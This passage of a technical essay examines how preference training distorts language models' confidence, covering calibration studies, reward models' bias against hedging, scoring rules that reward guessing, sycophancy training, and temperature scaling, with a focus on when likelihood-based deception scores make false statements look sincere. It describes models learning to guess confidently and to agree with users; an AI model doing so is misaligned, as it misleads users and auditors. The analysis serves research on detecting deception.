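The first term does not depend on the model. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. The result is well known, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this short proof.

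Training that reaches the optimum therefore multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. For two answers $a$ and $b$, the constant cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\;e^{(r_a-r_b)/\beta}$$

Suppose the original model assigns a probability of 0.60 to Canberra and 0.40 to Sydney as the capital of Australia, the reward is 0.2 higher for Canberra, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The odds on Canberra rise from 1.5 by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, to 11.1, which is a probability of 0.92. If the reward is instead 0.2 higher for Sydney, perhaps because raters who don't know the capital find Sydney more plausible, the probability of Sydney rises from 0.40 to 0.83.

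The table shows how these results depend on $\beta$.

| $\beta$ | Canberra, if the reward favors it (originally 0.60) | Sydney, if the reward favors it (originally 0.40) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

When the KL penalty's weight $\beta$ is large, the model's probabilities still reflect those it had before preference training, but a small $\beta$ pushes the favored answer's probability close to 1, whichever answer that is. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that without the penalty, all the probability goes to the answer with the highest reward, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

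Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as a Bayesian update, in which the original model is the prior and the reward is the evidence. On this interpretation, the new probability of 0.92 would be a reasonable belief if a reward gap of 0.2 were strong enough evidence to multiply the odds on Canberra by 7.4. But the reward measures approval, and developers don't choose $\beta$ to weigh evidence about capitals.

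Reward can make a model overconfident even if it depends only on whether the answer is correct. Suppose that, on a group of questions, the original model gives its top answer a probability of 0.60 and its second answer 0.40, and is perfectly calibrated. Training then gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model can't distinguish the questions where its top answer is right from those where it is wrong, so the top answer gets an average reward of 0.6 and the second gets 0.4. The gap is again 0.2, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 the trained model gives its top answer 92% of the time, although that answer is still right on only 60% of the questions.

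A model that answers at its original 60/40 odds is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, while the more decisive model is right 58% of the time. A reward for correct answers therefore encourages the extra confidence, which pretraining would penalize.

For a deception score, the more serious problem is that likelihood now reflects approval as well as belief. Suppose the reward has raised the probability of Sydney to 0.83, and the model tells a user that Australia's capital is Sydney. Even under a neutral prompt, a disbelief score based on likelihood is only 0.17, so the statement looks sincere, although the original model favored Canberra. The score does not distinguish between a model that has lost the information about Canberra and one that has only stopped reporting it.

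Training can also cause the opposite error. If it raised the probability of Canberra from 0.60 to 0.92, a later denial would look like a more blatant lie than the original belief would justify. The original probability cannot be recovered from the final one alone, because 0.92 could also come from an original probability of 0.10 and a reward gap of 0.46.

Real training only approximates this optimum. It may stop early, and the model has to generalise from rewarded responses to questions it has not seen. RLHF Book's *Lecture 6* notes that modern post-training runs many rounds of feedback and optimisation. If a second round started from the first round's result and used the same reward and $\beta$, the probability of Canberra would rise from 0.92 to 0.99. For any particular model, the formula predicts the direction of the change more reliably than its size.

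### Preference collapse

A reward gap of 0.2 may correspond to a very slight human preference. Reward models usually assume that the chance a rater prefers $a$ to $b$ is

$$P(a\succ b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}}$$

so a gap of 0.2 means that 55% of raters prefer $a$. Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO to reach the same optimum directly from the raters' comparisons, under the same assumption. With either method, a 55% majority is enough to move Canberra from 0.60 to 0.92.

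Preference collapse means that a model favors one response more strongly than the human preference proportions warrant. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, describe the typical result as

$$\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_w)+\pi(y_l)}>P(y_w\succ y_l)$$

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, explains the mismatch and shows that it arises even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. With $\beta$ at 1, the trained model matches the human proportions only if the original model gave both responses the same probability. In the paper's illustration, 70% of people prefer apples to oranges, but a model might favor apples 90% of the time. At $\beta=1$, this would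 happen if the original model gave apples a probability of 79%. If the original model had given apples only 20%, the trained model would give them 37%. A small $\beta$ magnifies the raters' preference, so the trained model is much more likely to exaggerate the majority.

In the extreme case, the original model gives one of the responses almost no probability, and training can hardly raise that probability. Xiao, Li and colleagues found many near-extreme cases in two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. When they generated two responses to the same prompt, one often had nearly all of the combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were more moderate. They suspect that some of this imbalance comes from length rather than plausibility, since every extra token lowers a response's likelihood. Stopping training early reduces the mismatch but cannot remove it, because the optimum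 itself does not match the proportions in which people prefer the responses.

These results concern preferences between whole responses. Xiao, Hou and colleagues argue that the same tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is correct. They tested four models trained with RLHF or DPO and found all of them overconfident.

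This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they chose these four models partly for their poor calibration. They left out the official Llama-3.1-8B, which was fairly well calibrated in their tests. They could not tell which stage of training that model represented, so it may not be a true exception. But their results don't establish that the problem is universal, as they describe it. The results also don't establish that collapse in conversation causes overconfidence on multiple-choice questions, since a reward for correct answers could produce it directly.

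### Rewards for sounding confident

Preference training can also change the confidence a model states, since raters and reward models evaluate that wording as part of the response. Two studies from 2024 examined whether raters and reward models favor confident wording.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) used RewardBench, a set of prompts, each with a better and a worse response. They added an instruction to each prompt to state confidence from 0 to 10, and attached a random confidence score to each response, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low. They had reward models rate two copies of the same response that differed only in this score. The reward models consistently rated the high-confidence copy higher, even when the response was the worse of its pair. When the better response had a low confidence score and the worse one a high score,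 the reward models rated the worse response higher much more often than they did without scores.

Leng and colleagues also compared models before and after preference training. On common-sense questions, the earlier versions gave a range of confidence scores, while versions trained with DPO or PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, mostly gave scores near the top. The researchers suggest that the reward models' bias may explain the change.

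Their own run of ordinary PPO complicates this explanation. The training prompts did not ask for confidence scores, so the reward model can't have encouraged high ones, yet the model's stated confidence still became less reliable. The cause could be a more general reward for assertive responses or something unrelated to tone.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked at words instead of numbers. They gave an open reward model 183 question-and-answer pairs about capital cities, with the answers phrased in 30 common ways. The average rewards were:

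| Phrasing | Example | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | "It's Nouakchott." | 4.03 |
| Strengthened | "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott." | 0.82 |
| Hedged | "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott." | −1.86 |

The reward model penalized hedging heavily, but it also scored plain statements above emphatic ones. This is compatible with the results of Leng and colleagues, who compared responses with high and low confidence scores but did not test the same responses without a score. The reward models in both studies could be penalizing doubt rather than rewarding certainty.

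Human choices showed a similar but much weaker pattern. Zhou and colleagues counted expressions of confidence in four preference datasets used to train the reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. In direct comparisons, hedged texts won 9% less often than plain ones. If the reward model's scores follow the usual formula, its gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged answers implies that raters would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time. Either the reward model greatly exaggerated a mild aversion to hedging, or the aversion is stronger for short answers about capitals than for the texts in the datasets.

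The dataset counts may also overstate how much raters disliked hedging itself, because they don't separate hedging from response quality. People and models tend to hedge when they are unsure, so hedged responses may have lost partly because they were worse.

Zhou and colleagues found a matching change in the models' language. Base versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 used more hedges than emphatic phrases, and the versions trained with RLHF did the reverse. People take a plain statement as a confident one. In a quiz about obscure capitals, participants relied on an AI assistant's plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as its emphatic ones, but on its hedged answers only about 10% of the time. Dropping "maybe" from a guess therefore misleads people about how much the model knows, even if the model isn't lying.

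Both studies are from 2024, and later support for their explanation is limited. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same claim about raters and reward models, for both RLHF and DPO, but cites earlier work for it. Dai and Wang found in 2026 that the newer models they tested still gave mostly high numbers, as the earlier results would suggest. But they did not compare these models with versions from before preference training, so their results can't show how much of this the training caused.

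### Why guessing pays

Many tests of language models also discourage them from expressing doubt. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. The variation suggests that the model was guessing, but each answer on its own looked like a statement of fact.

Their explanation is that most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, a guess earns $p$ points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure.

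Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade conversations on a scale, but even there "I don't know" may score lower than a passable response with invented details. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* also argues that right-or-wrong grading favors guessing.

Kalai and colleagues argue from incentives and did not run an experiment to measure how those incentives affect training. Their argument assumes that developers choose models and methods that do well on these tests. The effect is more direct if developers use the same grading as a reward in training. Suppose a model answers "I don't know" 70% of the time on a group of questions and otherwise gives its best guess, which is right 20% of the time. The guess earns 0.2 on average and "I don't know" earns 0. With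 $\beta$ at 0.1, the formula for the optimum raises the share of guesses from 30% to 76%, although the model knows no more than before.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target $t$ in the instructions and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only if $p$ is greater than $t$. A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 gives 3 and 0.9 gives 9. (*Why Language Models Hallucinate* prints 2 for the target of 0.75, which does not fit its formula.) In the example above, a target of 0.5 would make the average score for guessing −0.6, and the trained model would almost never guess.

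*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives three complementary explanations for hallucination: the effects of training and grading, raters' preference for responses that agree with them, and a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues dispute that hallucination is inevitable, since a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know" would never state a falsehood.

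Scoring answers by disbelief can easily make a model that has learned to guess look deceptive, as it did with the guess of Sydney. The best-answer gap avoids that mistake, but it is only as accurate as the belief scores used to calculate it. If preference training has raised the belief score of a guess from 0.20 to 0.90, its disbelief falls from 0.80 to 0.10, and the guess looks like sincere knowledge.

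## How well calibrated each signal is after post-training

The theory of preference training gives the likely direction of the distortion but not its size. Post-training, which is everything that follows pretraining, also includes imitation of example responses and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Researchers have measured how well calibrated answer probabilities, P(True) and verbalized confidence remain after post-training, and the results depend heavily on which answers they counted.

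### Answer probabilities

The first prominent measurement came from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On a subset of MMLU exam questions, OpenAI compared the model's probability for each option letter with how often that option was correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 for the pretrained model and 0.074 after post-training. The two versions were about equally accurate on average on the multiple-choice exams OpenAI tried, so post-training seems to have changed the model's confidence much more than its knowledge.

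An ECE of 0.074 looks small partly because of the way OpenAI counted. Each question contributed four probabilities, one for each option. Suppose a model gives its favorite letter 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each, and is right on 70% of the questions. If only the chosen answers count, the ECE is 0.97 − 0.70 = 0.27. If all four options count, the three unchosen ones are each right 10% of the time, and the ECE is

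$$\tfrac14(0.97-0.70)+\tfrac34(0.10-0.01)=0.135$$

The probabilities of the four answer options add up to 1, so if a model puts too much on its favorite, it puts too little on the others. Averaging the calibration error over all four options therefore gives roughly half the error of the usual method, which measures only the favorite. By the usual method, GPT-4's error of 0.074 would be about 0.15.

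Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, made the same comparison for six open-weight models. They separated the effect of post-training from that of the chat format normally used with post-trained models, which marks where the user's and assistant's turns begin. They tested each base model with a plain prompt, then its post-trained version with the same prompt and again in the chat format. The table gives the ECE of the option probabilities on MMLU.

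| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| **Average** | **0.062** | **0.193** | **0.220** |

On average, the ECE rose by 15.8 percentage points, 13.1 from the training and 2.7 from the chat format, while accuracy rose by 4.8 points. Within each family, the larger model ended up better calibrated.

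These figures reflect everything the developers did after pretraining, so they can't show how much of the loss of calibration came from preference training. The best hint is still the comparison by Nakkiran and colleagues, in which one small model stayed fairly well calibrated through instruction training but became much less calibrated after preference training with DPO.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe the option-probability ECE figures as counting all four options, as OpenAI did, but the values are too high for that. Gemma 3 4B answered 58% of the questions correctly in the chat format. If it had put 100% probability on every answer it chose, its ECE would have been 0.21 counting all four options and 0.42 counting only the chosen ones, and the published value is 0.42. The figures therefore seem to count only chosen answers, so the fair comparison for the average of 0.22 is GPT-4's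 0.15, not its 0.074.

### Stated confidence on chosen answers

If post-training worsens the calibration of token probabilities, a confidence level that the model writes out might be a better guide. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues tested this in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) on five models trained with human feedback: GPT-3.5 (then the model behind ChatGPT), GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat. They used 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and all 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions.

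Token probabilities were unavailable for most of these models, so Tian and colleagues asked each question ten times and used the most common answer's share of the responses as its likelihood. They compared this with a probability that the model wrote next to its best guess. The table gives the ECE of both, counting only the chosen answer.

| Model | TriviaQA, repeated | TriviaQA, stated | SciQ, repeated | SciQ, stated | TruthfulQA, repeated | TruthfulQA, stated |
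|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.451 | 0.389 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.445 | 0.350 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.432 | 0.440 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.409 | 0.345 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.405 | 0.386 |

Stated confidence had the lower ECE in 12 of the 15 comparisons, and the three exceptions all involve Claude. The paper's often-cited claim that asking for confidence can halve the ECE depends largely on the prompt. With a single guess, GPT-4's ECE fell by 69% on TriviaQA but by only 8% on SciQ and 21% on TruthfulQA. When the prompt asked for four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers used the most probable one, GPT-4's ECE on SciQ fell to 0.056.

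Tian and colleagues used each company's default sampling settings, which put Claude's likelihoods at a disadvantage because Claude's defaults included a strict top_p cut-off of 0.7. With that cut-off, a first token with a probability of 0.7 would begin all ten replies, and the answer's share of the replies could be 1. The GPT and Llama models had no such cut-off, and asking GPT-3.5 twenty times instead of ten made no meaningful difference, so the main result does not depend on this.

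No signal was well calibrated on TruthfulQA. Part of the error may come from popular misconceptions the model learned as true, which ECE can't distinguish from a faulty confidence score.

The signal with better calibration also sometimes ranked answers less well. Tian and colleagues measured ranking by dropping the least confident answers step by step and averaging the accuracy of those that remained. (Unlike AUROC, this measure also rises with accuracy, so small differences mean little.) On TriviaQA, Claude 1's stated confidence had a lower ECE than repeated answers but scored worse on ranking, at 0.839 against 0.915. Llama's stated confidence had the lower ECE on all three sets but ranked answers less well on two of them. For GPT-4, repeated answers ranked slightly higher than stated confidence on TriviaQA, at 0.950 against 0.937, but much lower on TruthfulQA, at 0.462 against 0.622.

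### Confidence in every option

The disbelief and best-answer gap scores both use the model's belief in a false statement, often one it would not choose under a neutral prompt. Good calibration on chosen answers is therefore not enough for a deception score, which also needs good calibration on answers the model would not choose. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested this more directly. They presented each of the four options in turn as the answer to an MMLU question and asked how confident the model was in it, using P(True), a stated percentage, or one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high".

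The table gives averages over the six models. The last column shows how much the post-trained models' confidence rose when the answer appeared as their own reply instead of in the user's message.

| Signal | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained in chat format | Rise in confidence for "own" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| Stated phrase | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

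In the chat format, P(True) had a lower ECE than stated percentages for all six models (0.23 versus 0.51 for Llama 3.1 8B, for example). It also had a lower ECE than the confidence phrases for every model except Gemma 3 4B.

This seems to contradict Tian and colleagues, who found that P(True) on GPT-3.5 was worse calibrated than stated confidence on all three sets of questions. Much of the difference comes from which answers are counted. Suppose a model always states 90% confidence, and its chosen answers are right 70% of the time. If only those answers are counted, its ECE is 0.20. If every option is counted, its ECE is 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65, because only one option in four is right. Stating high confidence in everything therefore adds little to ECE under the first method if the model is usually right, but adds a lot under the second. Also counted over every option, Gemma 3 4B's stated percentages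 had an ECE of 0.71, close to the 0.75 of a model that says 100% to everything.

The two studies also used different models and questions, and Tian and colleagues had to estimate P(True) from repeated replies, so counting may not be the whole explanation. But the second count is more relevant for judging deception. If a model gives both Canberra and Sydney 90%, an auditor can't tell from those scores whether it disbelieved "Sydney".

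Stated percentages were already poorly calibrated in the base models, so post-training can't be the only cause. P(True) worsened proportionally more, with its ECE rising from 0.10 to 0.29, but the effect varied widely between models. Llama 3.1 70B ended at 0.11, while Gemma 3 4B went from 0.02, the best of the six, to 0.65, the worst.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured ECE, Brier scores and average confidence in this experiment, but not AUROC, so their results don't show how well each signal ranked the options.

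### Answers presented as the model's own

The last column shows how much confidence rises when the proposed answer appears in the assistant's turn instead of the user's, with the question, the answer and the request for confidence unchanged. All six models were more confident when the answer was in their own turn, on all three signals. Qwen3 30B's stated percentages rose by 35 points, while Llama 3.1 70B's rose by only 1.5 points.

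The experiment does not show whether models overrate their own answers or underrate the user's, since every version attributed the answer to one or the other. But the "own" version was less well calibrated. Its ECE was higher in every comparison, by an average of 0.10 for P(True), 0.18 for percentages and 0.26 for phrases, though a few of the differences were not statistically significant. The models hadn't written most of the answers presented as their own. The researchers placed all four options in the assistant's turn, including ones the model would hardly ever choose, so putting an answer there is enough to raise the model's confidence in it.

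This bias makes false statements look more sincere in a deception score. Suppose a model gives a false claim a P(True) of 0.30 when a user proposes it. If an auditor instead asks about the claim right after the model has made it, an average rise of 0.16 would bring P(True) to 0.46 and lower disbelief from 0.70 to 0.54, even if the model's opinion of the fact had not changed.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

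Much recent post-training rewards models for correct answers rather than human approval. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such training on Qwen3-8B. They trained the model on maths problems for about 120 steps with GRPO, which has the model answer each problem several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. They then tested it on five sets of competition and exam problems. The starting model, used with its reasoning mode off, had already been post-trained, so the results show the effect of further training rather than the difference from a base model.

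| Signal | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-based, before | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.796 |
| Token-based, after | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.749 |
| Stated, before | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.609 |
| Stated, after | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.532 |

(Ma and colleagues define the token-based score as the product of all the token probabilities in a response. Over hundreds of tokens that product would be close to zero, and their average confidence was around 0.9, so they presumably adjusted it for length.)

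The ECE fell for both signals, although the paper focuses on growing overconfidence. Accuracy had risen by 11 points, which narrows the gap between accuracy and high confidence even if confidence tracks errors no better than before. To separate the two effects, Ma and colleagues also computed the calibration error using only the bins where confidence exceeded accuracy. By this measure, overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for the token-based score but fell from 0.426 to 0.363 for stated confidence.

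Under the published formula, the overconfident bins contribute only part of the ECE, so their total cannot exceed it. But the reported overconfidence value, 0.362, is well above the ECE of 0.248. The values make sense if the average covers only answers in overconfident bins. In that case, training reduced the share of answers in those bins but increased the average overconfidence within them. The claim that this kind of training makes models overconfident would then hold for only one of the two signals, on one of the two measures.

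After training, both signals got worse at ranking answers to the maths problems. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones hardly better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.532, but the token-based score still had an AUROC of 0.749, despite its ECE of 0.248. Rewarding correct answers does not always worsen ranking, however. On three sets of programming problems, for which Ma and colleagues give a single confidence score per model, the AUROC rose after training from 0.634 to 0.693, from 0.659 to 0.788 and from 0.802 to 0.821.

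### Training a model to agree

In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) tested whether rewarding a model for agreeing with a user's false claims damages its calibration, also using Qwen3-8B. Each training prompt contained a planted wrong answer. The model received +1 for agreeing with it, −1 for contradicting it and +0.2 for hedging, with up to 0.5 more for confident wording. Training ran for 750 steps. A control model learned from 3,000 trivia questions with correct answers.

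Calibration did not collapse, contrary to the paper's title. On 1,000 MMLU questions, the ECE of the option probabilities was 0.097 for the original model, 0.099 for the control and 0.103 for the model trained to agree. The difference of 0.006 is not statistically significant (p = 0.38). Accuracy fell only slightly, from 55.6% to 54.9%. The largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin rose from 0.199 to 0.223, which is in the expected direction, but one bin out of eleven holds few questions.

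This null result is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, the training may not have worked. Before training, the model corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts, and the main results don't include how often it did so afterwards. Second, the test was an ordinary exam, with no user to agree with. A model could have learned to defer to people and still answer exam questions as before. Auditors could then still use its probabilities on neutral questions as a record of what it believes, but Sahoo did not test for this.

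The 95% interval for the final ECE runs from 0.082 to 0.135. A large loss of calibration from this amount of training is therefore unlikely, but the study could have missed an increase of 0.02 or 0.03. Sahoo suggests longer training and direct imitation of agreeable responses as stronger tests.

### Frontier models in 2026

Developers publish little about the calibration of their current models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine model families, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. None of them gives a calibration figure, though all give results on dozens of benchmarks. They call their review illustrative rather than complete, and note that OpenAI's GPT-4 report did include calibration results, a practice later releases did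 not follow.

The contents of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 list tests of factual hallucination and honesty under pressure, but none of calibration. On factual questions without access to sources, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. These results don't measure how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

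Most of the available numbers therefore come from outside tests, nearly all of which use stated confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. The questions were split equally among spatial reasoning, calculations, specific words from well-known books, and practically unknowable facts, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

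Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Guessing at random and always writing 25% would give 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, recent model, came last at 0.367, mostly because it was overconfident on the spatial and book questions.

Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. On the unknowable ones, the stronger models usually wrote 25% but were right considerably more often. The scoring of refusals may also have helped OpenAI's models and the Gemini 2.5 models, which refused many of the questions about books, mostly on copyright grounds. ffrench-Constant and colleagues counted a refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence, which receives an average penalty of 0.1875, whereas a wrong answer at 90% confidence receives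 a penalty of 0.81.

Claude Opus 4.6 looks entirely different on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. Scale AI, one of the organisations behind it, takes the confidence that each model states and computes a root-mean-square calibration error. This squares the gap in each bin before averaging and takes the square root at the end, so large gaps count for more than they do in the ECE. An encyclopedia article, *Humanity's Last Exam*, reproduces Scale AI's figures from February 2026:

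| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 34.4% | 46% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% |
| Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80% |

Average confidence can exceed accuracy by at most the calibration error, so Claude's average stated confidence was no higher than about 80%. That would be reasonable on an easier test, but here about two thirds of its answers were wrong. Although the two tests use different measures, question difficulty probably explains most of the difference between Claude's results. An auditor can't assume that a model's calibration figure for one kind of question holds for another.

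Errors in the exam's answer key may add to these figures. An investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the official answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. A model that confidently gave the right answer to a question with a wrong official answer would count as overconfident.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) measures both calibration and ranking for a stronger model, using open problems in mathematics. The researchers had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsolved conjectures from geometric analysis, choosing only those where it put its own chance of success at 50% or more, and state that chance for each. These estimates are like P(IK), except that the model writes them as numbers. The researchers removed 13 entries that were already solved, badly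 formulated or otherwise unusable, and the model worked on the other 87 for up to three weeks.

The model settled nine of the 87 conjectures, with proofs or counterexamples that a computer checked. Its stated probabilities implied that it would settle about 54. They averaged 0.617, against a success rate of 0.103, and the ECE was 0.513. They were far too high to use as probabilities, but with an AUROC of 0.714 they were still useful for deciding which conjectures to try first. The model settled four (24%) of the 17 conjectures to which it had given at least a 75% chance, and five (7%) of the other 70.

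The design somewhat exaggerates the overconfidence. The model chose problems because it rated its chances highly, and picking the highest of many uncertain estimates favors those that are too high. The ranking result is also uncertain. With only nine successes, the AUROC has a standard error of about 0.1 by a common approximation, and several of the solved problems were closely related. Khaitan and colleagues report that the model often mistook a plausible reduction of the problem for a full proof. It gave only one 90% estimate, for a problem it failed to solve.

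### The signals compared

*CALIBER* (2026), a paper on confidence before and after reasoning, reports both AUROC and ECE. In the studies above that allow the same comparison, several signals with a large ECE kept some ability to rank. The table lists the figures by signal. They come from different models and questions, so they show how each signal can perform after training but don't support a direct comparison between signals.

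| Signal | Access needed | Calibration after training | Ranking ability | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer likelihood, from token probabilities | Token probabilities | ECE on MMLU averaged 0.22, against 0.06 in base models | AUROC 0.75 on maths after further reinforcement learning | Probability piles up on one answer, right or wrong |
| Answer likelihood, from repeated answers | Text only, many requests | ECE 0.07–0.15 on trivia, 0.41–0.45 on common misconceptions | Ahead of stated confidence for Claude 1, far behind for GPT-4 on misconceptions | A mistake the model always makes looks like certainty |
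| P(True) | Token probabilities, or many requests | ECE 0.11–0.65 with every option counted | Best of the three output-based scores that Gekhman and colleagues compared | Rises when the answer appears as the model's own |
| Verbalized confidence | Text only, one request | ECE 0.02–0.44 on chosen answers, 0.41–0.71 with every option counted | AUROC 0.70 in Kim and Kang's tests, 0.53 on maths after further reinforcement learning | High numbers for almost any answer |
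| Stated chance of success, before an attempt | Text only, one request | ECE 0.51 on open conjectures | AUROC 0.71, from nine successes | Mistakes a promising approach for a solution |

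## Correcting the signals, and what correction cannot recover

Some of the distortion that training causes in a model's confidence is regular enough to correct afterwards. If the probabilities are nearly always too extreme, a single rule can make them all less extreme without changing the model. This can make a score a better predictor of accuracy, but it is harder to establish that the score also becomes a better measure of belief.

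### Temperature scaling

The simplest correction divides the log-odds between any two answers by a constant $T$, called the temperature. For answers with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_k$, the corrected values are

$$p_i^{(T)}=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities closer together. One chooses the value of $T$ that gives the correct answers the highest average log-probability on a set of labelled questions. Suppose a model assigns 0.92 to the more likely of two answers on every question, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. The best temperature is then about 6, which turns 0.92 into 0.60. The method needs token probabilities and labelled questions, and takes almost no computation.

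In a quick experiment, Kadavath and colleagues applied temperature scaling to a model they had trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. The model's probabilities looked very poorly calibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected them on three different sets of questions. One would expect this if preference training had simply multiplied the log-odds by about 2.5. Earlier results on gender bias are consistent with this explanation, because RLHF models had bias scores much like those of a base model at a lower temperature. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that adjusting the temperature can't correct.

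The table shows an example of such a distortion, using the question of Australia's capital. It gives the results of applying a temperature of 2.5 to the two cases from the discussion of reward, where training favored Canberra in one and Sydney in the other by the same amount.

| Answer the reward favors | Before preference training | After | After, with $T=2.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
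| Sydney | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.65 |

The correction moves Canberra most of the way back to 0.60, but Sydney wrongly stays above one half. Raising the temperature to about 6 returns Canberra to 0.60 but still leaves Sydney at 0.57. The reward added a fixed amount to the log-odds, and dividing the total by a temperature can shrink it but can't change its sign. Undoing the training would require subtracting what the reward added, and that amount differs from question to question. If this model tells a user that the capital is Sydney, the correction raises its disbelief score from 0.17 to 0.35, but its original probabilities would have given 0.60.

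A temperature can also fail on questions unlike those it was fitted on. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, tested four models on multiple-choice exam questions, choosing models that were poorly calibrated after RLHF or DPO. They fitted the temperature on either similar exam questions or Alpaca, a set of general instructions with responses. The table gives the ECE.

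| Model | Uncorrected | Temperature from Alpaca | Temperature from exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

Fitting a single number, the temperature, on exam questions cut the error by about half or more in all four models. Fitting it on Alpaca instead made two of them worse than they were without correction.

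### The base model as a reference

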